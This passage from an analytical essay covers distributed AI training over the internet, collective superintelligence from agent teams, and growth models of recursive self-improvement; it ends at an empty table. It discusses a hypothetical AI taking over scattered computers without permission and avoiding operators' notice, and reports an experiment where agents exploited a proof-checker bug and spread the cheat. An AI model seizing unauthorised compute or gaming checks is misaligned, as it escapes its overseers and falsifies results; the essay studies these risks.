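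Growth in computing power therefore increases the number of copies much more readily than their speed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and more efficient programs together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year. If this continued for a decade, people could run ten billion copies of today's systems for every one they can run now. Suppose one of these systems needs a thousand reasoning steps to solve a problem, and each step takes a minute and depends on the one before. Ten billion copies would still need almost seventeen hours, unless one of them found a shorter route.

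## Whether one AI can be trained or run on computers far apart

The chips that train a large AI model usually sit in one place, but most of the world's computers are scattered across homes, offices and data centres. In 1993 Vinge suggested that a large network of these scattered computers, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. He described the internet as a combined human and machine tool, with its millions of users as the intelligent agents. He thought that if computers spread into everyday objects, everything people had made might seem to wake up suddenly.

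Vinge's suggestion that a network could wake up is hard to test because he did not explain how it would happen. It is easier to test whether scattered computers can train or run a single AI as a cluster does. The answer depends mainly on how much data the computers need to exchange and how often.

### A million volunteers

Some work needs hardly any communication between computers. Volunteers for Folding@home let their computers simulate how proteins move. When the project turned to the Covid-19 virus in 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, conservatively estimate that it reached 1.01 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, five times the peak speed of Summit, then the fastest traditional supercomputer.

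Folding@home could use so many machines because its researchers had found a way to divide a long simulation into short ones that run independently. A volunteer's computer contacts the project's servers to collect a piece of work and to return the result. In between, it works alone for anywhere from tens of minutes to a few days, so a delay of a tenth of a second on the connection makes no difference.

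### Why training needs so much contact

Training an AI model is harder to divide between sites, because sites that each process part of the data have to combine their gradients at every step before any of them can continue.

If a model has a trillion parameters and each site sends two bytes for each of them, each site must send two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending that once takes 40 seconds at 400 gigabits a second and about 4.4 hours at one gigabit a second. It would take about three days at 60 megabits a second, which is a typical home upload speed according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Training a large model takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and the sites would have to repeat the transfer at each one. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, this way over home connections would take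 5,000 years.

Sites can reduce the traffic by exchanging data less often and sending less each time. If they synchronise every 500 steps and compress the data to a quarter of its size, each exchange takes about 67 minutes at one gigabit a second, or an average of eight seconds per step. If a step takes five seconds to calculate, the sites still spend longer sending than calculating. At two gigabits a second the average falls to four seconds, so the sites can finish sending the data while they calculate the next 500 steps.

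### Training apart, then averaging

The best-known way to synchronise less often is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a method that works in rounds:

1. Every site receives a copy of the same model and its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains its copy for several hundred ordinary steps without contacting the others.
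3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the round began.
4. The sites average these movements.
5. They use the average to update the shared model, and each site starts the next round from the result.

For example, a parameter might start a round at 0.50 and end it at 0.54, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.53 on four sites. The average movement is +0.02. The update also includes momentum, so if the parameter rose in earlier rounds, it moves a little further in the same direction. Douillard and colleagues found that using momentum worked much better than plain averaging.

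Averaging can fail if the copies become too different. If one driver steers left around a tree and another steers right, the average of their routes goes into the tree. The sites therefore have to synchronise often enough to keep their copies similar.

Douillard and colleagues tested the method on a model with 150 million parameters. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In each case, training began from the same partly trained model:

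| Method | Computation | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Eight times the batch, synchronised at every step | 8 | 1 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo on eight sites, synchronised every 500 steps | 8 | 1 | 15.02 |
| Eight times as many steps, one after another | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo outperformed ordinary synchronised training while using a five-hundredth of the communication. But Douillard and colleagues tuned the averaging step and left the ordinary training settings unchanged, which may have put the synchronised run at a disadvantage. Their largest model also had only 400 million parameters.

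Adding sites soon stopped helping. Perplexity was 14.91 with 16 sites and 14.96 with 64, which used four times as much computation. Epoch AI estimates from later tests in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If this trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and nobody has trained a model on nearly that many sites.

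Later versions of DiLoCo make better use of the connection. The original method leaves it idle for hundreds of steps, then sends updates for all the parameters at once. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into groups and sends updates for one group at a time while training continues.

### Models trained over the internet

Several organisations have used these methods on real internet connections. The table estimates each run's computation with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token:

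| Model | Parameters | Training text | Machines | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 112 H100 chips in 14 groups | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants' machines | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 160 B200 chips in 20 groups | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
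| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100 chips in five US data centres | 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that its sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronised for seven, so they spent 84% of the time training. The model was about as capable as an ordinary model trained with a similar amount of computation.

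In Covenant-72B, the largest of these runs by computation, each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 parameter changes, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). This reduced each group of 4,096 changes from 131,072 bits to 896, and a complete update from 288 gigabytes to about two. A site could upload that in 16 seconds at one gigabit a second, but it also had to download the other sites' updates. Each site kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's changes.

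Anyone with eight B200 chips could join the Covenant run, so the organisers had to guard against useless or malicious contributions. A program tested samples of the updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It marked a participant down if an update helped more with random text than with the text assigned to that participant, which suggested the participant had copied someone else's work.

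Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Llama 2 did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 84.3% to Covenant's 80.6%. The two models were trained on different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet, but it shows that the method can produce a competent model of this size. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) says that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned now.

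Training a model on computers far apart does not always succeed. Lidin and colleagues also tested a version of Nous Research's Consilience, which scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

In the Covenant run, every site had to hold the whole model. Orion-100B avoided this by dividing the model's layers into 16 stages, each on a single chip in a different place, with three copies of each stage. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that compression cut the data passing between stages from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. While training, the chips worked about 65% as fast as they would have side by side. They also spent 22 minutes synchronising after every 100 minutes of training, which lowered their overall speed to about 53%.

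These figures come from the developer. Orion-100B was a demonstration that stopped after two days. It had more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its training used about a seven-hundredth as much computation. At its speed of 9,000 tokens a second, training on a trillion tokens would have taken about three and a half years, not counting the pauses.

Prime Intellect later made INTELLECT-2 by using reinforcement learning to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model further, with help from more than 800 scattered machines. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks them, and the developers adjust the model to make the successful attempts more likely. The machines can make these attempts independently, even with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so much of the work resembles Folding@home. INTELLECT-3 used similar methods on a larger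 scale, but Prime Intellect trained it at a single site, so its results are not evidence about training over the internet.

### One company with several data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes such community projects from runs in which one large company links its own data centres. Such a company can afford much better connections, and it spreads training across sites mainly to get enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that five gigawatts of power is hard to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states.

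Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among several data centre buildings, which were probably close together. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which mentions both examples, examines whether a company could do this on a much larger scale. Its hypothetical network has 23 data centres in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre and using ten gigawatts in total. They would train a 72-trillion-parameter model and synchronise at every step, which would avoid the loss of quality caused by infrequent averaging.

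Each training step would take about 4.8 seconds to calculate. Signals would take 0.024 seconds to travel around the network. Sending the gradients would take another 0.19 seconds at six million gigabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even if the chips stopped work during each exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

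This plan is only a calculation, and it leaves out the failures and engineering work that a long-distance network would add. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large site as long as they can find enough power for one. But the calculation makes distance look like a minor obstacle for anyone who can lay their own cables.

Google DeepMind has shown that much slower links can also work. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of two to five gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation between distant sites, but not necessarily faster than in a single data centre.

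### Could scattered computers catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest runs in data centres. The internet runs were growing about twentyfold a year, while the data-centre runs were growing about fivefold. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years.

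Epoch AI doubts that they will continue for so long. It thinks finding enough computers will be harder than overcoming bandwidth limits, because developers have not yet combined all the known ways of reducing traffic. Epoch AI estimates that Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, more than twice the conservative estimate by Zimmerman and colleagues. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. In one week it could do 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about three times the amount used to train Covenant-72B.

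The AI in Kelly's courier scenario would not need volunteers, because it takes over the internet's unused computers without asking. Training can use machines that are only sometimes available. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the paper behind DeepMind's announcement, describes training a two-billion-parameter model with extra chips that were available only part of the time, as spare capacity might be at night. When four times as many groups of chips shared half of the work, training took 62% of the original time. Perfect use of the extra chips would have given 62.5%, so the saving was about as large as it could be, and the model was no worse.

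But the extra groups were all large enough to hold the model, and most home computers could not hold a trillion parameters, which would take two terabytes of fast memory. With compression like Covenant's, a home connection could upload an update to a model of that size in about an hour. But an AI that took over home computers would have to divide the model among many of them, as Cruz did with rented chips, and replace each machine whose owner switched it off. It could instead take over data centres, where the chips are much better suited to the job, but their operators might notice.

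### One line of thought across a network

Running a trained model requires sending much less data between computers than training it does, but delays matter more. Suppose eight computers in different places each hold an eighth of a model's layers, and a message takes 0.05 seconds to get from one to the next. Producing a token requires passing data through all eight and back to the first, which takes 0.4 seconds even if the calculations take no time. The next token has to wait for this one, so the model produces at most 2.5 tokens a second, a little slower than people talk.

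More bandwidth would hardly reduce the delay, almost all of which comes from distance and from the equipment along the route. In a model like Covenant-72B, each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes each, these take only about two thousandths of a second to send, even at the speed of a home upload.

The model in the last section, which ran on chips in one data centre, could write up to 550 tokens a second. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 18 seconds, while the scattered model would need more than an hour. Splitting each layer between distant computers would be far slower, because a model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer would need eight seconds for every token.

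The scattered model can still do a lot of work in total, because a computer waiting for the next token of one answer can work on other answers. If a thousand people used the model at once, it could write 2,500 tokens a second in total, provided the computers could keep up with the arithmetic. If each site has room for a complete model, it makes more sense to run a full copy at each site and let the copies exchange messages.

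### What the theorems about agreement rule out

Two results in computer science, CAP and FLP, limit how well separated machines can agree. People sometimes take them as limits on intelligence.

The CAP theorem applies to systems that keep copies of the same data in different places. While the connection between the copies is down, no such system can guarantee both matching, up-to-date copies and an answer to every request. Suppose an airline has one seat left on a flight, and its computers in Paris and Tokyo each keep a list of free seats. If the connection fails and a customer in Paris asks for the seat, the Paris computer can either refuse the sale until the connection returns or sell the seat and risk that the Tokyo computer has sold it too.

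More intelligence would not remove this choice, because information about what has just happened in Tokyo has not yet reached Paris. A clever designer could, for instance, decide in advance that only Paris may sell the last seat, but customers in Tokyo would then have to wait.

In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if messages can take any length of time and even one computer might fail, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the others will reach agreement. This result is called the FLP theorem. Suppose three computers have to choose between two plans by majority vote. Two have voted for different plans, and the third is silent. The first two cannot tell whether the third has crashed or its message is late. If they wait, they may wait forever. If they set a deadline, the missing vote may reach one of them in time and the other too late, so that they choose different plans.

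Real systems get around this by setting time limits, trying again or making some choices at random, and they nearly always agree in the end. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, accepts that a system that can wait can often avoid the difficulties in both theorems. In his view, the theorems limit how quickly a distributed system can guarantee a response.

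Both theorems are about guaranteed agreement, not intelligence, and an AI may not need its parts to agree exactly. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* applies the idea behind CAP to training. Conventional training keeps every copy of the model identical, so one broken chip can stop thousands of others. The decoupled method lets the copies differ for a while, and a central program combines whatever updates have arrived. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, a chip failed every 26 seconds on average. Eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could carry on without the broken chips.

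Too little agreement does harm a model, though. In a test with eight groups of chips running at different speeds, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares three rules for when to combine updates:

| Rule | Time spent on useful work | Average score on text tests | Average score on image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Continue as soon as one group reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
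| Continue after one group reports and a short extra wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The short wait restored nearly all the lost quality, and it left no chips idle because the groups could keep training while the central program waited.

Takahashi argues that Vinge's network, a mind spread across the internet, would react too slowly to have much power to predict and control events unless it found a way around communication delays. Slow reactions would be a serious handicap when fractions of a second mattered, such as in stopping an attack on its own computers. They would matter much less if the network had three weeks to plan a factory. The network could keep copies of itself near the places where it needed to react fast, but those copies would have to act before messages from the rest of the network arrived.

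## Whether many AI systems together are smarter than one

Copies of an AI in different data centres can cooperate without forming a single mind. Each copy could be an agent, an AI system that works on a task over many steps and uses tools such as a web browser. The agents could exchange messages as colleagues do, which requires sending far less data between sites than splitting one model across them. Aircraft companies regularly design airliners that no engineer could design alone. If AI agents could cooperate as well as the engineers at these companies, a group of them might be superintelligent even if none of its members was.

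### A company staffed by AI

Genewein and colleagues consider a group of AI agents working together a plausible route from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers might design such a group deliberately, for example as a fully automated company. It might also grow out of a market in which agents buy and sell each other's services and prices guide them to the most valuable work. Genewein and colleagues cite *Economy of Minds* (Qi and colleagues, 2026) on such markets. They also cite it as one of several recent studies of how the gain from extra agents depends on the task and on how the group is organised.

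This route matters most if individual AIs stop improving at about the human level. If computing kept getting cheaper, people could run millions of them. Together they might outdo any human organisation even if none of them were a genius, which would make them a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

An AI organisation might also need fewer layers of management. If each manager in a human company supervises ten people, 10,000 workers need 1,000 managers, who need 100 managers above them, and so on up to one chief executive. A worker's report passes through three managers before it reaches the chief executive, and each may leave something out. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee.

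Suppose each of the 10,000 workers writes 500 words a day, for a total of five million. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than eight working weeks to read one day's reports. An AI could read them far faster, but it might not be able to consider them all at once, because a model with room for a million tokens can hold only about 750,000 words. Such a model would have to work from summaries, as a human chief executive does, but with fewer layers of them.

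### What copies can share

People cannot copy what they know into each other's brains. Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that this limit, short lives and the brain's fixed capacity shaped human intelligence. Language and teaching let people pass on part of what they know. Writing preserves it after they die, and companies and scientific journals combine the work of people who could never have learned it all themselves.

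A machine that can copy its memory does not need these methods. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger may not be so bad for an intelligent system that can first send its data to another copy. A person has to learn everything from well under a million hours of experience, while a million copies of an AI could gather a million hours in one hour.

It is less clear that the copies could combine what they had learned. The LessWrong post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* claims that copies would collaborate better than people because they could all receive the same extra training and understand anything one of them wrote. A commenter replies that extra training on one task slightly harms performance on others. If so, nobody could merge a million separately trained specialists into one model of the same size that had all their skills.

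The commenter also mentions mornings when they cannot understand code they wrote the night before. They have the same brain in the morning, but they have lost the details they had in mind. Copies of an AI can have the same problem. If one copy has spent six hours on a program and another has never seen it, the first has to explain what it learned or pass on its whole record of the work for the second to read. The copies can do this much faster than people, but until they do, the second lacks what the first learned.

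### A thousand copies of the same mistake

Averaging many people's estimates often works well because their errors partly cancel out. But copies of one AI may err in the same direction. For example, if the records they learned from leave out the cost overruns on most bridges, every copy will tend to underestimate the cost of a new bridge.

Suppose the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Half of each copy's average squared error then comes from something all the copies share, and half is its own. Averaging a thousand copies almost eliminates the second half but leaves the first untouched. Two independent judges would also halve the squared error, so the thousand copies are worth about two independent judges. In general, if r is the correlation, n copies are worth this many independent judgements:

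n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation | Value of 10 copies | Value of 1,000 copies | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The figure of 0.5 is an illustration, and the real correlation will vary from task to task. But the table shows why using different models can help more than adding copies of the same one. At a correlation of 0.5, ten different models with a hundred copies each would be worth about 20 independent judgements if different models made unrelated errors. In practice they would be worth less, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

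Voting can make a group less accurate than its members. If 101 independent voters each have a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, compared with about 98% if each has a 60% chance. Human groups can also become collectively stupid, which *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) raises as an objection to people who expect superintelligence from groups of agents because humanity is collectively intelligent.

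Shared errors do less harm when a computer can check the answers. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof, and 300 have a 95% chance. The checker rejects the failed attempts, so they only waste computing time. But more attempts don't help if the proof needs an idea that no copy can think of.

Genewein and colleagues leave open how much more a group of near-identical language models can achieve together than its members can separately. They think human groups gain from dividing up work and from having specialists with different skills. Copies of a model can easily divide up work, but Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial. Telling one copy to act as a lawyer and another as an engineer gives neither any knowledge the other lacks.

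### Problems that do not divide well

*Questions about the Future of AI* asks how large the penalty will be when a problem is split among several workers and none of them sees the whole. For example, thirty people could read a detective novel in twenty minutes by taking one chapter each. But the solution might depend on a slow clock in chapter 3 and a train timetable in chapter 27. The reader of chapter 3 has no reason to mention the clock, so thirty good summaries might not contain the answer.

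Dividing a problem can also lead to a worse solution. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube, which can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The shortest solutions follow little pattern, and listing them takes a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers complete one stage at a time, such as a single face, and take about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. Griffiths attributes this use of intermediate goals to limited computing power. A group of agents that splits up a task because it is too large for any one of them may also end up with a worse solution.

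Agents also have to keep each other informed. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 agents form almost 50 million pairs. If every agent sent every other agent a 100-word message each day, each would have to read about a million words a day. If coordinators each supervised ten agents or ten other coordinators, the group would need only about 11,000 links, but a coordinator can become a bottleneck.

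The company behind the programming tool Cursor had this problem. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that an earlier group of its agents included an "integrator" to resolve conflicts between their changes, but the integrator created more bottlenecks than it removed. In the new version, planners break a goal into smaller tasks and workers carry them out, so no agent has to track both the goal and the details. Even then, two planners sometimes built the same thing in different places without knowing it. The company had the agents record their decisions in shared documents and wrote new software to manage up to a thousand changes a second.

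A company asked the old and new versions of its multi-agent system to rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access. The new version passed every test in a collection of millions of database queries, while the old one got stuck in conflicts between its agents' changes. The company was testing its own product, and it compared two ways of organising agents, not a group with a lone agent. But the result suggests that good organisation can matter as much as the number of agents.

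Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to use a lot of research effort at once as something technology can improve. Cursor's software for managing changes is a small example. Technology can therefore reduce the penalty for dividing work, but steps that depend on one another still limit the speedup, as Amdahl's law describes for computers.

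### Experiments on teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, December 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from three companies. Across 180 combinations of model, team and task, whether teams did better than single agents depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can study different parts of a question separately, teams with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. In a planning game where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

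Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents helped little or did harm once a single agent could already do about 45% of the tasks. Mistakes multiplied much more in teams whose members worked separately than in teams with a coordinator that could catch them.

These results come from 2025 models, which had little training in working together. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has since explained that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages.

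When Anthropic tested groups of agents running a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, the biggest improvement still came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten, according to Understanding AI. With two hours to work, a hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty, but the smaller groups caught up given more time.

In a September 2026 paper described by Understanding AI, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams of AI agents scored higher than single agents on some tests, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. One task was finished only by a team. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress along the way. The paper covers only a few examples, but even one is enough to show that a team can sometimes do more than save time.

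Part of the explanation may be that agents make different mistakes when they see different information. Cursor gave one reviewer the full record of a worker's actions, a second only the result, and a third only the whole program. None of them caught every error, but together they were more reliable. Near-identical copies might therefore add something to one another if each had different information, but a thousand copies given the same file and question would be much less useful.

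### How quickly the gains shrink

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated how much time extra agents save. His essay *Swarm Scaling* (2026), which Understanding AI quotes, borrows a formula that economists use for human teams. If one agent would take a certain time, N agents finish faster by a factor of:

N<sup>λ</sup>

Here λ is 1 if the agents never get in each other's way and 0 if extra agents are useless. For groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7, similar to the estimates for people. A hundred agents would then finish 10 to 25 times as fast as one. They would also use 4 to 10 times as much computing in total, because each would contribute less than it could alone. According to Understanding AI, λ may rise as companies get better at training agents to cooperate.

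Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents help much less with solving harder problems than with finishing tasks sooner. In the clearest experiments on larger teams, he finds that each tenfold increase in agents adds at best a constant amount to the score, and often adds less than the previous increase did. If every tenfold increase added five percentage points, raising a score from 50% to 70% would take 10,000 times as many agents.

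Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like, and expects to revise his view as more arrives. Test scores also measure difficulty imperfectly, since the last few problems in a test may be much harder than the rest. His conclusion is compatible with Ord's, because Naam's is about how hard a problem a group can solve and Ord's is about how quickly the group finishes.

### Large groups at work

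In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working at the same time for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. A single agent would need a hundred years to work that many hours. But if Ord's range applied to this case, one agent could have solved the problem in one to just over six years, because so much of the group's work would have been duplicated or wasted.

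Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence the problem needed 10,000 agents. He said a thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried this because such runs are so expensive. He gave less than 10% of the credit to using many agents and most of it to the model. By Ord's figures, a thousand agents would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of less than four.

Agents can organise themselves to some extent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents had coordinated their work without being told to. One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* also reports that newer models could organise the work themselves. Its author, who teaches managers, had expected people to have to design groups of agents as carefully as they build companies.

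Agents that communicate can spread bad ideas as well as good ones. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, in which agents at a simulated conference tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly picked up the trick and used it on problems they had not solved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheats or call in the experimenters.

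The number of agents an organisation runs is a poor measure of what they achieve together. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had about 30,000 agents running at once, but they may have been working on thousands of unrelated tasks rather than collaborating. That same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show AI producing a sustained doubling in its pace of development.

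### More speed or more ability

One can tell whether a group has more ability or only more speed by comparing it with a single agent that has as much time as it needs. A hundred copies that each make ten attempts at a proof finish sooner than one copy that makes a thousand, but they have no other advantage. The same is true of any task that splits into independent pieces, such as translating a thousand letters.

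A group gains ability when its members contribute something that one agent would lack even with more time. They might have different training or information, or they might divide a task that is too large for one agent to keep track of, as Cursor's planners and workers do. The advantage of dividing tasks could shrink as models get larger memories or single agents get better at keeping notes. Copies with the same training and information mostly just produce more output, although people can pick out the best answers if they have a reliable way to check them.

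Speed can still decide what a group achieves by a deadline. Genewein and colleagues also include speed in their standard for superintelligence, so a group could partly meet that standard by being fast. If the mind with a data centre and a week ran 10,000 copies of itself, Ord's range implies that they could do in that week what one copy would do in roughly two to twelve years. That might be enough to prove a theorem that one copy could have proved eventually, but it would not help with one that needed an idea none of the copies could reach.

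## Whether AI improving AI can lead to a singularity

If none of an AI's copies can find the idea needed to solve a problem, they could try to design a better AI that can. That AI might then design an even better one, as Good argued in 1965. The sequence could speed up or slow to a stop, depending on how much each improvement helps with finding the next.

### The standard growth model

Most models of this process start from one equation, which gives the speed at which an AI's ability, A, grows:

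k × A<sup>r</sup>

The constant k sets the starting speed, and r determines how that speed changes as ability increases. If r is 1, an AI with twice the ability improves twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is more than 1, each doubling takes less time, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the strict sense.

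The table gives an example in which ability starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 50% a year:

| Ability reached | Years if r = 0.5 | Years if r = 1 | Years if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 1.75 |
| 1,024 | 124 | 13.9 | 1.998 |

If r is 2, ability becomes infinite after exactly two years. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a similar model from Bostrom's 2014 book, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

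Toby Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), he treats such an equation as useful if it describes growth well for a while, before some limit takes over.

The forum post *Why AI may not foom* illustrates r by sorting all the possible improvements to an AI's software from easiest to hardest and dividing them into groups that each double its quality. If each group takes twice as much work as the one before, an AI that has just become twice as good will finish the next group in the same time as the last. Progress slows down if the work more than doubles, and speeds up if it less than doubles.

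Economists make the same comparison with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, the speed of progress is:

δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1 − β</sup>

Here L is the number of researchers and δ measures how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. With a fixed number of researchers, progress in this model is always slower than exponential.

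AI could change this by supplying the researchers. Suppose A is the efficiency with which computers run AI researchers, so that doubling A doubles the number of researchers the same chips can support. L is then proportional to A, and the model turns into the original equation with:

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers do 1.62 times as much useful work. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency also makes new ideas harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.71. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 15% with each doubling. If β is 0.9 instead, the growth rate falls by 13% with each doubling. A modest error in either λ or β can therefore change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

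Ord points out that this models an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion, because it yields more and more AI researchers who need not be any cleverer. He considers it something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### Improvement comes in rounds

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in rounds. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. A listener hardly notices such short steps, but a round of AI improvement can take months.

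If every round takes the same time, there can be no singularity. Suppose each round lasts a month and squares the AI's ability, so that it goes from 2 to 4, then to 16 and 256. After a year, the ability is a number with 1,234 digits. That is still finite, as it will be on every later date, because only a finite number of rounds can fit in before then.

A singularity therefore requires the generation time, the length of one round, to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the rounds become very short, but their total length grows without limit. Passing the ten-year mark takes 12,367 rounds, and only finitely many rounds come before any date. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit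 into two years.

Ord proves that a singularity occurs in this setting exactly when the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains from all the rounds add up to more than any fixed level. The size of each gain matters little. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, an AI that gains just one point per round will pass every possible score before the end of the second year.

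Ability can double faster and faster without ever becoming infinite, so some alarming charts are easy to misread. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and successive models multiply ability by 2, 4 and 16. The time per doubling falls from twelve months to six and then three, although each model still takes a year. Ord gives the example of an AI whose ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued for a year, ability would grow about 310-fold, but it would remain finite however long the pattern lasted.

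### Solomonoff's example, with a floor

Ray Solomonoff, who invented the ideal method of prediction that Yudkowsky uses as a standard, described a simple model of an intelligence explosion in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Suppose that AIs running on those computers take over the work of making them faster, and that the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite.

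Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could keep shortening the rounds for ever. If no round can take less than three months, there are five doublings by the end of year 4 and nine by the end of year 5. The table shows the total gain in speed for several minimum lengths:

| Shortest possible round | Gain by year 4 | Gain by year 5 | Gain by year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
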